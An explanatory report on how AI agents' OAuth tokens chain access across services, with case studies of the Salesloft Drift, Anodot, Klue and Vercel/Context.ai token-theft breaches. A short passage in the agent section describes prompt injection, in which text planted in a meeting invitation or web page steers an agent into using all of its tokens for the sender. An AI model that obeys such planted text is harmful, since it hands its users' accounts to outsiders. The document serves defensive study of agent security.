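# How AI agents' access tokens are chained across services, and how that access can be limited

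## Tokens, delegation and the ways an agent's access can grow

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and takes those actions on other systems, such as searching a mailbox, moving a meeting or editing a file in a code repository. Each of those systems requires a credential, usually an access token, which is a string that a service accepts as proof that its holder may perform certain operations. The user or their employer usually grants the agent this token, with some idea of what it will allow.

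A token for one service may also give access to a second, either because the first service holds a password for the second or because the second lets in anyone who can read a message sent to the first. Security engineers knew about this problem decades before AI agents existed, and most of the terms for it come from them. Agents make it worse in a few specific ways, which are easier to understand after seeing how tokens and delegation ordinarily work.

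### One request from start to finish

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for granting access tokens on the web. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins by describing the practice OAuth replaced, in which a user who wanted an outside program to fetch her data gave it her password. The program could then do whatever she could, with no time limit. She could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that had it. An attacker who broke into any one of those programs got the password too.

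OAuth gives the program a weaker credential of its own. Suppose a user, Ana, wants an assistant to read her calendar. Hardt distinguishes four roles. Ana is the *resource owner*, because she can grant access to the data. The assistant is the *client*. The calendar service, which holds the data and checks tokens, is the *resource server*. The *authorization server* issues tokens after a user or a policy approves. It may be part of the calendar service or a separate system, such as her employer's sign-in server, and a single authorization server may issue tokens for many resource servers. In the version of the flow that Hardt prefers, the request runs like this:

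1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with a request for permission to read her calendar.
2. Ana signs in there and approves. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code.
4. The assistant presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues an access token.
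5. The assistant sends the access token to the calendar service along with its request.
6. The calendar service checks the token and returns the events.

All of this applies whether or not the client contains a language model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), treats an agent that calls outside services as another client application. It takes existing OAuth practice as the starting point for securing the agent.

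### What a token permits, and who can use it

In step 4 the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived token that the assistant can use to get new access tokens without asking Ana again. The assistant sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the calendar service. Under Hardt's rules, the new access tokens can have only the same permissions or narrower ones, so the refresh token cannot widen what Ana approved. But it can keep her approval in effect long after she has forgotten giving it.

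Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies the assistant's token from a log file can therefore use it just as the assistant does. The alternative is a sender-constrained token, which works only with a key that its rightful user holds.

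Two properties limit what a bearer token can do. One is its *scope*, the named set of operations it permits, such as reading calendar events. Scopes are coarse. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a scope specifies a type of operation but not its details. A bank can ask a user whether an agent may make transfers, but the user can't limit that permission to a $100 transfer to Bob. Ana has the same problem. She may only care about Thursday's events, but the token gives access to the whole calendar.

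The other is the *audience*, the service for which the authorization server issued the token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues note in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) that a token with several scopes and several target services permits every scope at every service. Suppose the assistant needs to read mail and write to the calendar. If it requests one token with the scopes "read" and "write" at both services, it gets four permissions when it needs only two, and one of the extra ones lets it write mail.

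Some programs run without a user like Ana. For a nightly backup job, an administrator creates a *service account*, an identity that belongs to software instead of a person. Hardt's client credentials grant covers this case: the program authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token for resources that it controls or that somebody arranged for it to access beforehand. This skips Steps 1 to 3, so no person looks at the request. Many agents run on service accounts and have whatever permissions the administrator set up, possibly for a different program.

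### Delegation and impersonation

In step 5, whether the calendar service can tell the assistant from Ana depends on what the authorization server wrote into the token. Jones and colleagues distinguish *impersonation* from *delegation*. In impersonation, the assistant acts for Ana with a token that names only Ana, so nothing in the token shows the calendar service that anyone else is involved. In delegation, the token names both Ana and the assistant and shows that the assistant is acting for her.

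The difference is visible in the tokens themselves. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of named statements, or claims, usually with a signature so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The standard gives a worked example of each kind:

| Claim | What it records | Impersonation example | Delegation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | the person on whose behalf the client acts | bdc@example.net | user@example.net |
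| `act` | the party that is acting | no such claim | admin@example.net |
| `aud` | the service meant to receive the token | one named service | the same service |
| `scope` | the permitted operations | orders, profile, history | status, feed |
| `exp` | when the token expires | an hour after issue | an hour after issue |

Both examples come from a *token exchange*, in which a client swaps one token for another at an authorization server. For impersonation the client submits only a token that represents the person. For delegation it submits a further token that represents itself, and the authorization server copies that identity into the `act` claim. The person's original token can also carry a `may_act` claim, which lists who may act for her, so that the authorization server has something to check the request against. (If the assistant passes work on to another agent, the `act` claims can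 nest, one inside the other.)

An impersonation token can be narrow and short-lived, and a delegation token with the same scope and audience gives access to exactly the same data, so delegation is not always safer. But a delegation token also identifies the assistant. This lets the calendar service apply a stricter rule to the assistant than to Ana, for instance by refusing to let it delete anything. The service's log will also show whether Ana or the assistant took each action. South reports that today an agent's call often looks just like the user's own in the log, which leaves an investigator with little evidence of which one acted.

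McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an internet draft from April 2026, that existing specifications provide the `act` claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify the kind of entity an actor is.

### Reach

Scope and audience describe what a token permits directly. A graph can show what its holder can eventually access. Each node is a credential, such as a token, a password or a signed-in session. An arrow runs from credential *a* to credential *b* if *a* lets its holder read or obtain *b*. The *reach* of a credential is everything its holder can access by following any number of arrows from it.

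Let R(c) be the set of credentials reachable from the starting credential c by a directed path, including c itself, and let S(x) be the set of services that accept credential x. The nominal reach of c is S(c). Its actual reach is the union of S(x) over all x in R(c).

A token that can only read Ana's mail can also give its holder access to other services. Suppose Ana uses a note-taking app, a project tracker and a file store, and all three sign users in by emailing them a link. Anyone can request a link by typing her address into the sign-in page, and the holder of the mail token can read the link in her mailbox and follow it to open a session as Ana. The graph has an arrow from the mail token to each of the three sessions, so the token reaches four services, including mail. Ana approved only reading, but a signed-in session in the file store normally allows writing and deleting.

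No mistake is visible in any single part of this example. The scope was minimal, the mail service enforced it, and sign-in by emailed link is a reasonable design. A reviewer would find the four only by looking at all the services together.

Researchers have drawn such graphs for people's personal accounts. *User account access graphs* introduced the formalism, and *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) used it in interviews with twenty people about their own setups. The graphs' nodes include devices, accounts and credentials. In one example, a locked phone displays text messages in full and a text message is enough to recover an email account, so a thief can take over the email account without unlocking the phone. Participants underestimated how important their critical accounts were. *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021) mapped 138 email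 accounts by their recovery settings and found loops in more than a quarter of the maps. A loop lets someone who holds one account easily gain another. These studies looked at people, not agents, and the interview sample was small, but agents' tokens open the same sorts of accounts.

Some services require two things at once, such as a password and a code from a phone. In the simple graph, an arrow from the password alone would overstate its reach. Hammann and colleagues colour the arrows to show which conditions must hold together and which are alternatives. Reach is then the smallest set that contains the starting credentials and, whenever it contains everything needed for one way of obtaining another credential, contains that credential too.

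An agent that holds several credentials can reach more services than those credentials reach separately. Suppose Ana also has an account at a bank that requires both an emailed link and a code sent by text message. Her mail token alone still reaches four services, and a token that reads only her text messages reaches one. A program that holds both tokens reaches six services rather than five, because it can also sign in to the bank.

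### Four routes by which access grows

The emailed link is one of several ways access can grow. Someone holding a token can find another credential, exchange the token for a stronger one, use it at the wrong service, or get a more privileged program to act on their behalf. Real break-ins often combine these methods.

The simplest way for an agent's access to grow is for it to find more credentials. Its token may open a mailbox, support ticket or code repository that contains a password or another token. The practice is much older than AI agents. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) modelled it inside computer networks as "credential chaining", in which an adversary steals credentials from one system, uses them to sign in to another, steals the credentials there, and repeats the process. The model's graph had an arrow from one system to another wherever an administrator account on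 the first had privileges on the second. The systems that spread an intrusion best were often unremarkable, so a defender who guards only the obviously valuable machines will miss some of those most useful to an attacker.

A holder can also exchange a token for a stronger one, meaning one that permits more operations, works at more services or lasts longer, if the authorization server's policy is lax. The standard leaves the decision about what to issue to that policy. Its main example is a legitimate use, in which a front-end service swaps a user's token for one that works only at one back-end service and expires after a minute. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server does not require the client to authenticate, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. An exchange also does not invalidate the old token, and revoking the old token does not automatically revoke the new one.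 In *AI Identity*, a report on standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write that a safe system must narrow the permitted actions at each handover, which engineers call *attenuation*.

Using a token at a service it was not issued for requires no new credential. Suppose Ana's employer has one authorization server for both the calendar and the payroll system, and the payroll system receives the assistant's calendar token. If it checks the signature and expiry date, both of which are valid, but does not compare the `aud` claim with its own name, it may let the assistant in. The scope might still prevent this if it names a calendar operation that the payroll system does not support, but a generic scope such as "read" would not. Whoever runs the calendar service could also try this, because they receive the token in step 5 and anyone who holds a bearer token can present it elsewhere.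 In the graph, this route adds no arrows but lengthens the list of services that one node opens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol by which AI applications call external tools and data sources, has its own rules about this audience check.

Getting a more privileged program to act is the hardest of the four to spot, because the attacker never touches the stronger credential. The program that holds it uses it on the attacker's behalf. The standard name for such a program is a *confused deputy*, from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

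Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the administrators gave it a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for his debugging output. He had no right to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to do so, and the billing information was lost.

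Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output files to other directories, but users had good reasons to do that. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could check for the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody else granted the compiler its licence for an unrelated reason.

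Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and authorize its use. A file name alone would not authorize access, so the user would give the compiler a capability for his chosen output file, which he could do only if he had one. The compiler would then use only that capability to write the file.

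The credential graph fits this route least well. The user at Tymshare never obtained the compiler's licence; he got the compiler to use it once for him, in an operation that it already performed for users. The graph can still have an arrow from "may give the deputy input" to the deputy's credential, but the arrow then means that the credential can be borrowed. How much someone can borrow depends on how many different things the deputy will do on request, and a compiler will do little more than write a file.

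### What an agent adds

An agent's developer cannot list in advance everything it will do on request. An ordinary program that synchronises calendars may hold a mail token that is far too broad, but anyone can read its code and confirm that it never requests a sign-in link. The excess permission goes unused. According to South, an agent chooses its actions while it runs and may choose differently the next time. Whether an arrow in the graph stays unused therefore depends on decisions the agent has not yet made. Otsuka and colleagues add that present agents acquire credentials as they work and take irreversible actions at machine speed, so a person has little time to notice an odd step.

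An agent is also often useful because it connects services, so it holds tokens for many of them at once. This gives it the combined reach shown in the example of Ana's bank. It can carry information from any of those services to any other, while each service has access to only its own part of the traffic.

Agents often use tokens that are not their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed strings that a program presents to a service), and others let them inherit a person's credentials. These figures are second-hand and should be treated with some caution. An organization that uses a shared key has roughly the same problem as Hardt's users before OAuth. It cannot cut off one agent without cutting off every agent that uses the key, and the key alone does not show which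 agent or person was behind a request.

The text an agent reads can also affect how it uses its access. Conventional software receives its instructions through buttons and forms, and treats the contents of an email as data. A language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and has to work out which parts to follow. *Prompt injection* occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads, such as an email, as instructions. Sharma and colleagues describe attackers who plant such text in web pages or tool results to steer how the agent uses its tools and credentials.

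This is a harder version of Hardy's problem, in which the compiler at least received a file name in a slot meant for file names. Someone who sends Ana a meeting invitation holds no token for her accounts. But if the meeting description contains instructions and her assistant follows them, the sender can use every token the assistant holds, for any action the assistant will take. Models ignore many injected instructions, so the arrow from "can send Ana an invitation" to the assistant's tokens works some of the time, and an attacker can send more than one invitation.

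## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025 and the credentials it exposed

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and turn the promising ones into sales leads. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. To get these leads into their customer records, many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud database where firms keep their sales contacts and often their support tickets. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services customers could connect. Drift held a token or key for each connection.

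In August 2025 intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce systems. They did not need to talk to the Drift chatbot, and the investigators describe no prompt injection or odd behaviour by it. Drift was useful to the intruders because it stored tokens, and any other product with the same connections would have worked just as well.

### How the intruders obtained the tokens

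Google published the first detailed account on 26 August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, traced the thefts to compromised OAuth tokens for Drift and found no flaw in Salesforce itself. They did not explain how the intruders had got hold of the tokens. Salesloft did so on 6 September, after hiring Google's incident response firm, Mandiant. Its statement, on what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, gives this sequence:

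1. From March to June 2025 the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep their source code. They downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. In the same months they explored the Salesloft and Drift applications.
3. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
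4. They used those tokens to read customers' data.

According to Mandiant's closing summary, the intrusion began on 22 March, four and a half months before the first known theft from a customer. Mandiant also reports that the intruders searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a script act on GitHub as a particular developer. They also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. One of these secrets probably gave them access to the AWS environment, though Salesloft has not confirmed this. Salesloft also has not explained how the intruders first got into the GitHub account.

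Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruders access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. In the credential graph, one node inside Salesloft had an arrow to every customer. A customer reviewing its own systems could see only the last arrow, from the Drift token to Salesforce.

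### From support tickets to other systems

The thefts from Salesforce lasted at least from 8 to 18 August. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruders counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's system and exported large volumes of data.

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift for the contact chat on its website, reconstructed the intrusion almost to the second from its remaining logs. On 12 August the intruders logged in to its Salesforce system with the stolen credential and listed every type of record there. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare's staff handled support tickets and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. They returned on 16 August to count the tickets. The next morning they exported the text of the tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it.

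The intruders did all this with access that Cloudflare had given to Drift. The token allowed Cloudflare's support tickets to be read in bulk, which a chat window that passes on visitors' messages does not obviously need to do.

Larsen and colleagues judged that the intruders mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the intruders searched them for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. Support tickets can contain such credentials because a customer with a failing connection may paste in a log or a key to help the support engineer. Some customers do this even though Cloudflare does not ask them to and Workday, a business software company that the intruders also hit, advises against it.

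The Drift token for Salesforce nominally gave access to only one service, but it also exposed any AWS account or data warehouse whose working key someone had pasted into a Salesforce ticket.

Someone whose key was pasted into a support ticket may never have heard of Drift. Suppose a small retailer sends Cloudflare a ticket containing an API token for the retailer's account. The safety of that account now depends on Cloudflare's Salesforce system, every program that can read that system, and Salesloft's GitHub account. The retailer didn't approve any of these programs and can't check them.

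Some evidence suggests that the intruders tried the keys they found. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they tested an API token that appeared to belong to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from but suggests that the intruders may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

### Drift Email and Google Workspace

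Salesloft initially said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts.

The tokens gave access only to mailboxes that somebody had specifically connected to Drift. Google revoked them and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. It also told every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, whichever service they were for.

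Elastic, a search software company, had received no notice that the breach affected it but investigated anyway. Its Salesforce system was untouched, but a Drift Email token may have given the intruders read-only access to one mailbox. Elastic found potentially valid credentials in a small number of that mailbox's incoming emails. If those credentials still worked, anyone reading the mailbox could have used them directly, without first requesting a sign-in link as the holder of Ana's mail token would have to.

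### What was confirmed and what was only possible

Cloudflare published the most exact count of credentials in its own exposed data. It searched the stolen ticket text, found 104 of its API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens. The count covers only tokens Cloudflare had issued, and the company warned customers to treat anything else they had shared in a ticket as compromised too.

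Other companies were less specific about what was exposed. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the data as mostly business contacts, internal sales account records and basic case data, with potentially more sensitive data for a limited number of customers. Workday reported that the intruders had seen a very small part of its Salesforce data, but no attachments, and had not accessed customers' own Workday systems. The company began searching all its tickets for credentials. On 4 September, more than two weeks after the thefts ended, the video company Brightcove added a warning to its *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025) that the shared information might include client secrets, API tokens and passwords.

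Google told CyberScoop that it knew of over 700 *potentially* impacted organizations, which is the best-known figure for the scale of the breach. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. Google's count can include companies for which Drift held a token that nobody used, while the 22 are only the companies that had come forward. The number of companies that lost data is probably between these two figures. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both write of hundreds of affected organizations, but they may be relying on Google's count.

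The sign-in company Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that someone tried to access its Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token but failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

The evidence that the intruders stole credentials is much stronger than the evidence that they used them to get into further systems. In late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations. *Salesforce data incident identified, linked to Third-Party Salesloft Drift*, from JFrog, another affected software company, also reports no sign that anyone had misused the company's data. Both findings are early, and a thief can keep a working credential for months before using it.

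### Why new passwords did not help and revocation did

If a company had learned of the theft on 15 August and made every employee change their password, the intruders could still have kept their access, unless the service cancelled tokens whenever a password changed. Users enter a password and any second factor only at step 2 of the OAuth flow, when they approve the connection, so a thief who already has Drift's token never has to sign in.

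The Hacker News reported that the intruders had also stolen refresh tokens, so waiting for the access tokens to expire would not have been a reliable defence either.

Multi-factor sign-in could still have helped later if the intruders had found a password in a ticket and tried to log in with it. It usually would not have stopped them from using an AWS access key or an API token, because programs use these with nobody present to type in a code.

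On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which it says invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead. Salesloft could not revoke those, so it told customers to revoke the keys themselves at each service.

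The revocation came three days after the export of Cloudflare's data. It had no effect on credentials inside the stolen text, because each remained valid until the service that issued it cancelled it. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August and says it replaced the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the intruders obtained them.

Revoking the tokens may not have removed the intruders from Drift's own systems. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion continues until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft brought the chatbot back on 16 September and gradually restored its connections to other services after that.

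### Anodot and Klue

Intruders soon used the same method against other companies that held customers' tokens. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes an attack from late October 2025 in which they stole tokens through Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce. Another target was Context.ai, an AI company whose lost tokens led to the Vercel breach.

A similar attack hit Anodot, which sells AI-driven analytics for detecting anomalies in company data, in April 2026. *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026) dates the first visible sign to 4 April, when Anodot reported outages in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services. Three days later, the press reported that thieves were using Anodot's tokens to take data from more than a dozen customers. Most of the thefts were from Snowflake, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*,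 an alert from the industry security group RH-ISAC. Snowflake confirmed unusual activity at a small number of customers, linked it to an outside integration, and said its own systems had not been breached. teiss reports that the thieves also tried the tokens on Salesforce, but the attempt was detected and blocked.

The video platform Vimeo confirmed that it had lost data through Anodot. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) lists the stolen data as technical data, video titles, metadata and some email addresses. A week later, ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) put the number of email addresses at 119,000 and reported that the extortion group ShinyHunters had published more than 106 GB of stolen data.

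In June 2026, an intruder stole customers' tokens from Klue, whose software gives sales teams information about competitors. Klue hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate and published the findings in its *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*. On 11 June, the intruder used a previously compromised GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connected Klue to other products. The code collected customers' access tokens, refresh tokens and other credentials. CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token.

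Huntress, a security company and Klue customer, gives a slightly different account. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, Huntress says the intruder got in with a long-unused API credential created for a prototype that Klue later abandoned. This may be the same credential described differently, or a second one. Either way, Klue had left a credential active that could be used to reach its customers' tokens. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from the regulator FINRA, lists nine services for which the intruder stole tokens, including Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and Zoom.

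Klue responded much faster than Salesloft had been able to. Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity on 12 June, a day after the intruder added the code, and Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced the OAuth credentials that morning. By then the intruder had taken data. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales communications, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026), and its staff received extortion emails on 16 June.

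## The Vercel breach of 2026 and one employee's grant to an AI tool

In April 2026 Vercel disclosed a breach that came through an AI tool it had never bought, whereas the companies that lost data through Drift had connected it to their systems themselves. Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies' developers and maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building them. One of its employees had signed up for a product from Context.ai, a small AI company, and connected it to a work Google account. An intruder stole the token for that connection from Context.ai and eventually read secrets that belonged to Vercel's customers.

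Both companies published statements on 19 April. Vercel kept updating its statement and declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026, but it never fully explained the middle of the chain.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications, which required tokens. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), someone broke into its AWS environment in March 2026 and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder then appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and files.

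Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the sequence in its security bulletin. The table matches each step to the ways access can grow.

| What the intruder reached | Credential or permission used | How access grew |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai's AWS environment | Undisclosed, possibly an employee's stolen credentials | Probably a found credential |
| The Vercel employee's Google token | Access to the AWS environment | Found credential |
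| The employee's Google Workspace account | The stolen token, with "Allow All" permissions | Use of the token at the service it was meant for |
| The employee's Vercel account | Control of the Workspace account | Undisclosed, probably a found credential or a sign-in that relies on Google |
| An internal Vercel environment | The employee's Vercel account | Undisclosed |
| Customers' environment variables | Internal access that could list and decrypt them | Found credentials |

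The explanation for the first link comes from *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* by Hudson Rock, which collects data from infected computers. Hudson Rock found that malware called Lumma Stealer had infected a Context.ai employee's machine in February 2026 and taken credentials for Google Workspace and several developer services. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection started the breach, because it has no other infection on record for Context.ai. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as part of the evidence. The explanation is plausible, but that statement doesn't mention malware.

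The third link is also unclear. Vercel writes that the intruder used the access to "take over" the employee's Workspace account, but an OAuth token does not normally let its holder sign in as the user. Either the intruder took a further step that Vercel has not described, or Vercel is using the phrase loosely.

Vercel also has not explained how the attacker got from the Workspace account to the Vercel account. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, described the escalation only as "a series of maneuvers". Trend Micro, which considers the move into Vercel's systems as a whole, suggests that the attacker may have used a sign-in that relied on the Google account, credentials in the employee's mail or files, or another internal tool connected through OAuth. The attacker could also have used an emailed sign-in link, as in the example of Ana's mailbox.

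Trend Micro first wrote that the intrusion began around June 2024, 22 months before disclosure. On 21 April it changed this to February 2026, about two months before disclosure, and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed secrets across the whole platform. The 2024 date conflicted with Context.ai's account, since the product that held the token did not exist until June 2025. February is when the malware infection at Context.ai occurred. Neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's statement gives the day on which the intruder first entered Vercel's systems.

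### How one employee's consent committed the company

Context.ai's *Security Update* stresses that Vercel was not a customer. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Neither company has published the exact scopes, but Trend Micro believes they covered email, files and the calendar.

In OAuth's terms, the employee was the resource owner because Google accepted the employee's approval. The mail and documents belonged to Vercel, but the consent step doesn't involve the employer unless an administrator has set a rule beforehand. The employee's one click gave an outside company ongoing access to a Vercel mailbox without a contract or a security review. Vercel's administrators could have found the app in a list Google keeps for them, but apps usually appear there a day or two after a user authorizes them.

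Google describes the relevant rule in its help pages for Workspace administrators. A setting called "Unconfigured third-party apps" covers every outside app on which an administrator has not yet made a decision. It has three options:

- Under the default, users can sign in to any app, and the app can request any of that user's data in services the administrator has left unrestricted.
- A stricter option allows only apps that request the user's name, email address and profile picture.
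- The strictest blocks every outside app until an administrator has configured it.

Either of the stricter options would have blocked the grant to Context.ai. If Vercel allowed such requests, the employee could still have asked an administrator to approve the app.

An administrator can also keep the default and restrict particular services. If Gmail is restricted, only apps that the administrator has trusted or given specific scopes can use it. Restricting Gmail also revokes the tokens of apps without this approval. A milder option blocks only the scopes that Google considers high-risk. For Gmail, these include reading messages, so either restriction would have kept Context.ai out of the employee's mail.

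Context.ai says that Vercel's configuration "appears to have allowed" the grant. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss its Workspace settings, and CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* notes that each company partly blames the other. Since the grant went through, Vercel had probably left the permissive default in place, although an administrator could have approved the app. In ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*, Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security says that most Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 environments still let any employee connect outside apps to a work account.

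Many early commentators blamed the broad permissions. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the path from one account to the next mattered too. Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the employee's Google account into their Vercel account, so it is unclear how much a narrower grant would have helped. If the intruder got in by reading a message, permission to read mail would have been enough, and an AI office assistant has an obvious reason to ask for that. If the intruder needed a more unusual permission, a narrower grant would have stopped them at the Google account.

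Context.ai shut down the consumer product after the March break-in, but this would not by itself have cancelled the stolen tokens, which Google had issued. Context.ai told one affected customer about the break-in at the time, but it learned of the token theft only in April, partly from Vercel. Until then, the product's other users had no warning that they should revoke their grants. Vercel estimates that the compromise may have affected hundreds of the app's users across many organizations.

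### Why the intruder could read customers' secrets

A website that runs on Vercel may need a database password or a key for a payment service. Developers usually supply these as environment variables, alongside harmless settings such as a web address. At the time, Vercel offered two kinds of variable, ordinary and "sensitive". Vercel's lesson *Sensitive Env Vars* explains that anyone with access to a project can read an ordinary variable in the dashboard. Once a developer has saved a sensitive variable, the website's code can still use it, but nobody can view it there again.

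Accounts of the breach disagree about whether Vercel encrypted the ordinary variables. Trend Micro says Vercel did not encrypt them at rest, meaning in storage, and Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* also calls the stolen credentials unencrypted. But Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypts all customers' variables at rest, which fits the bulletin, in which the intruder "decrypts" them. Whether they were encrypted made little difference to the outcome, because encryption at rest protects against someone who copies the stored data, but Vercel's systems decrypted an ordinary variable for anyone with permission to view it, and the intruder had obtained that permission.

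Rauch said that customers could "designate" variables as "non-sensitive". In practice a variable fell into that category whenever a developer did nothing, so a database password counted as non-sensitive unless somebody had turned on a switch. Vercel's own lesson warns that the switch is easy to miss. It appeared only when a developer created a variable. To protect an existing one, the developer had to delete it, create it again and redeploy the site. A team's owner could require protection for all new variables, but that rule was optional as well and left the old ones readable. (The lesson dates from July 2026, after the breach, but Trend Micro's description from April also has the switch off by default.)

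The switch seems to have protected those who used it, since Vercel reports that only non-sensitive variables were stolen. But the protection is limited, because the website's code must still be able to read the secret, and an intruder who can change that code could make it reveal the value. Vercel advised customers to check for unexpected recent deployments.

Vercel has not said how many secrets the intruder read. It first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. That credential estimate is too high because it counts every variable as a credential.

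Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or even their whole account would not be enough, because the stolen secrets might still work elsewhere. The most serious possibility was that the intruder had altered Next.js or another of Vercel's published packages, which other companies build into their own software. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

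One customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach, about a leaked API key that he had kept only on Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. The key may also have leaked in some other way. Vercel's investigation found several customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident. According to CyberScoop, Rauch explained that malware had been collecting keys to Vercel accounts from people's computers. Whoever obtained those keys also went quickly through the readable variables.

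### The seller and the suspected use of AI

Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered the stolen data on a criminal forum and demanded $2 million. According to Help Net Security, the post later disappeared and the real ShinyHunters denied involvement. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an imposter. Hudson Rock attributes the breach to ShinyHunters, but the main evidence it presents is the sale post. The seller also claimed to have source code and employee records, but nobody has independently verified this claim.

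Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel. The company's bulletin calls the attacker highly sophisticated on much the same grounds but doesn't mention AI. Vercel has not published logs that would show whether the attackers used AI, and speed alone is weak evidence because an ordinary script can also list variables faster than a person.

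### What Vercel changed

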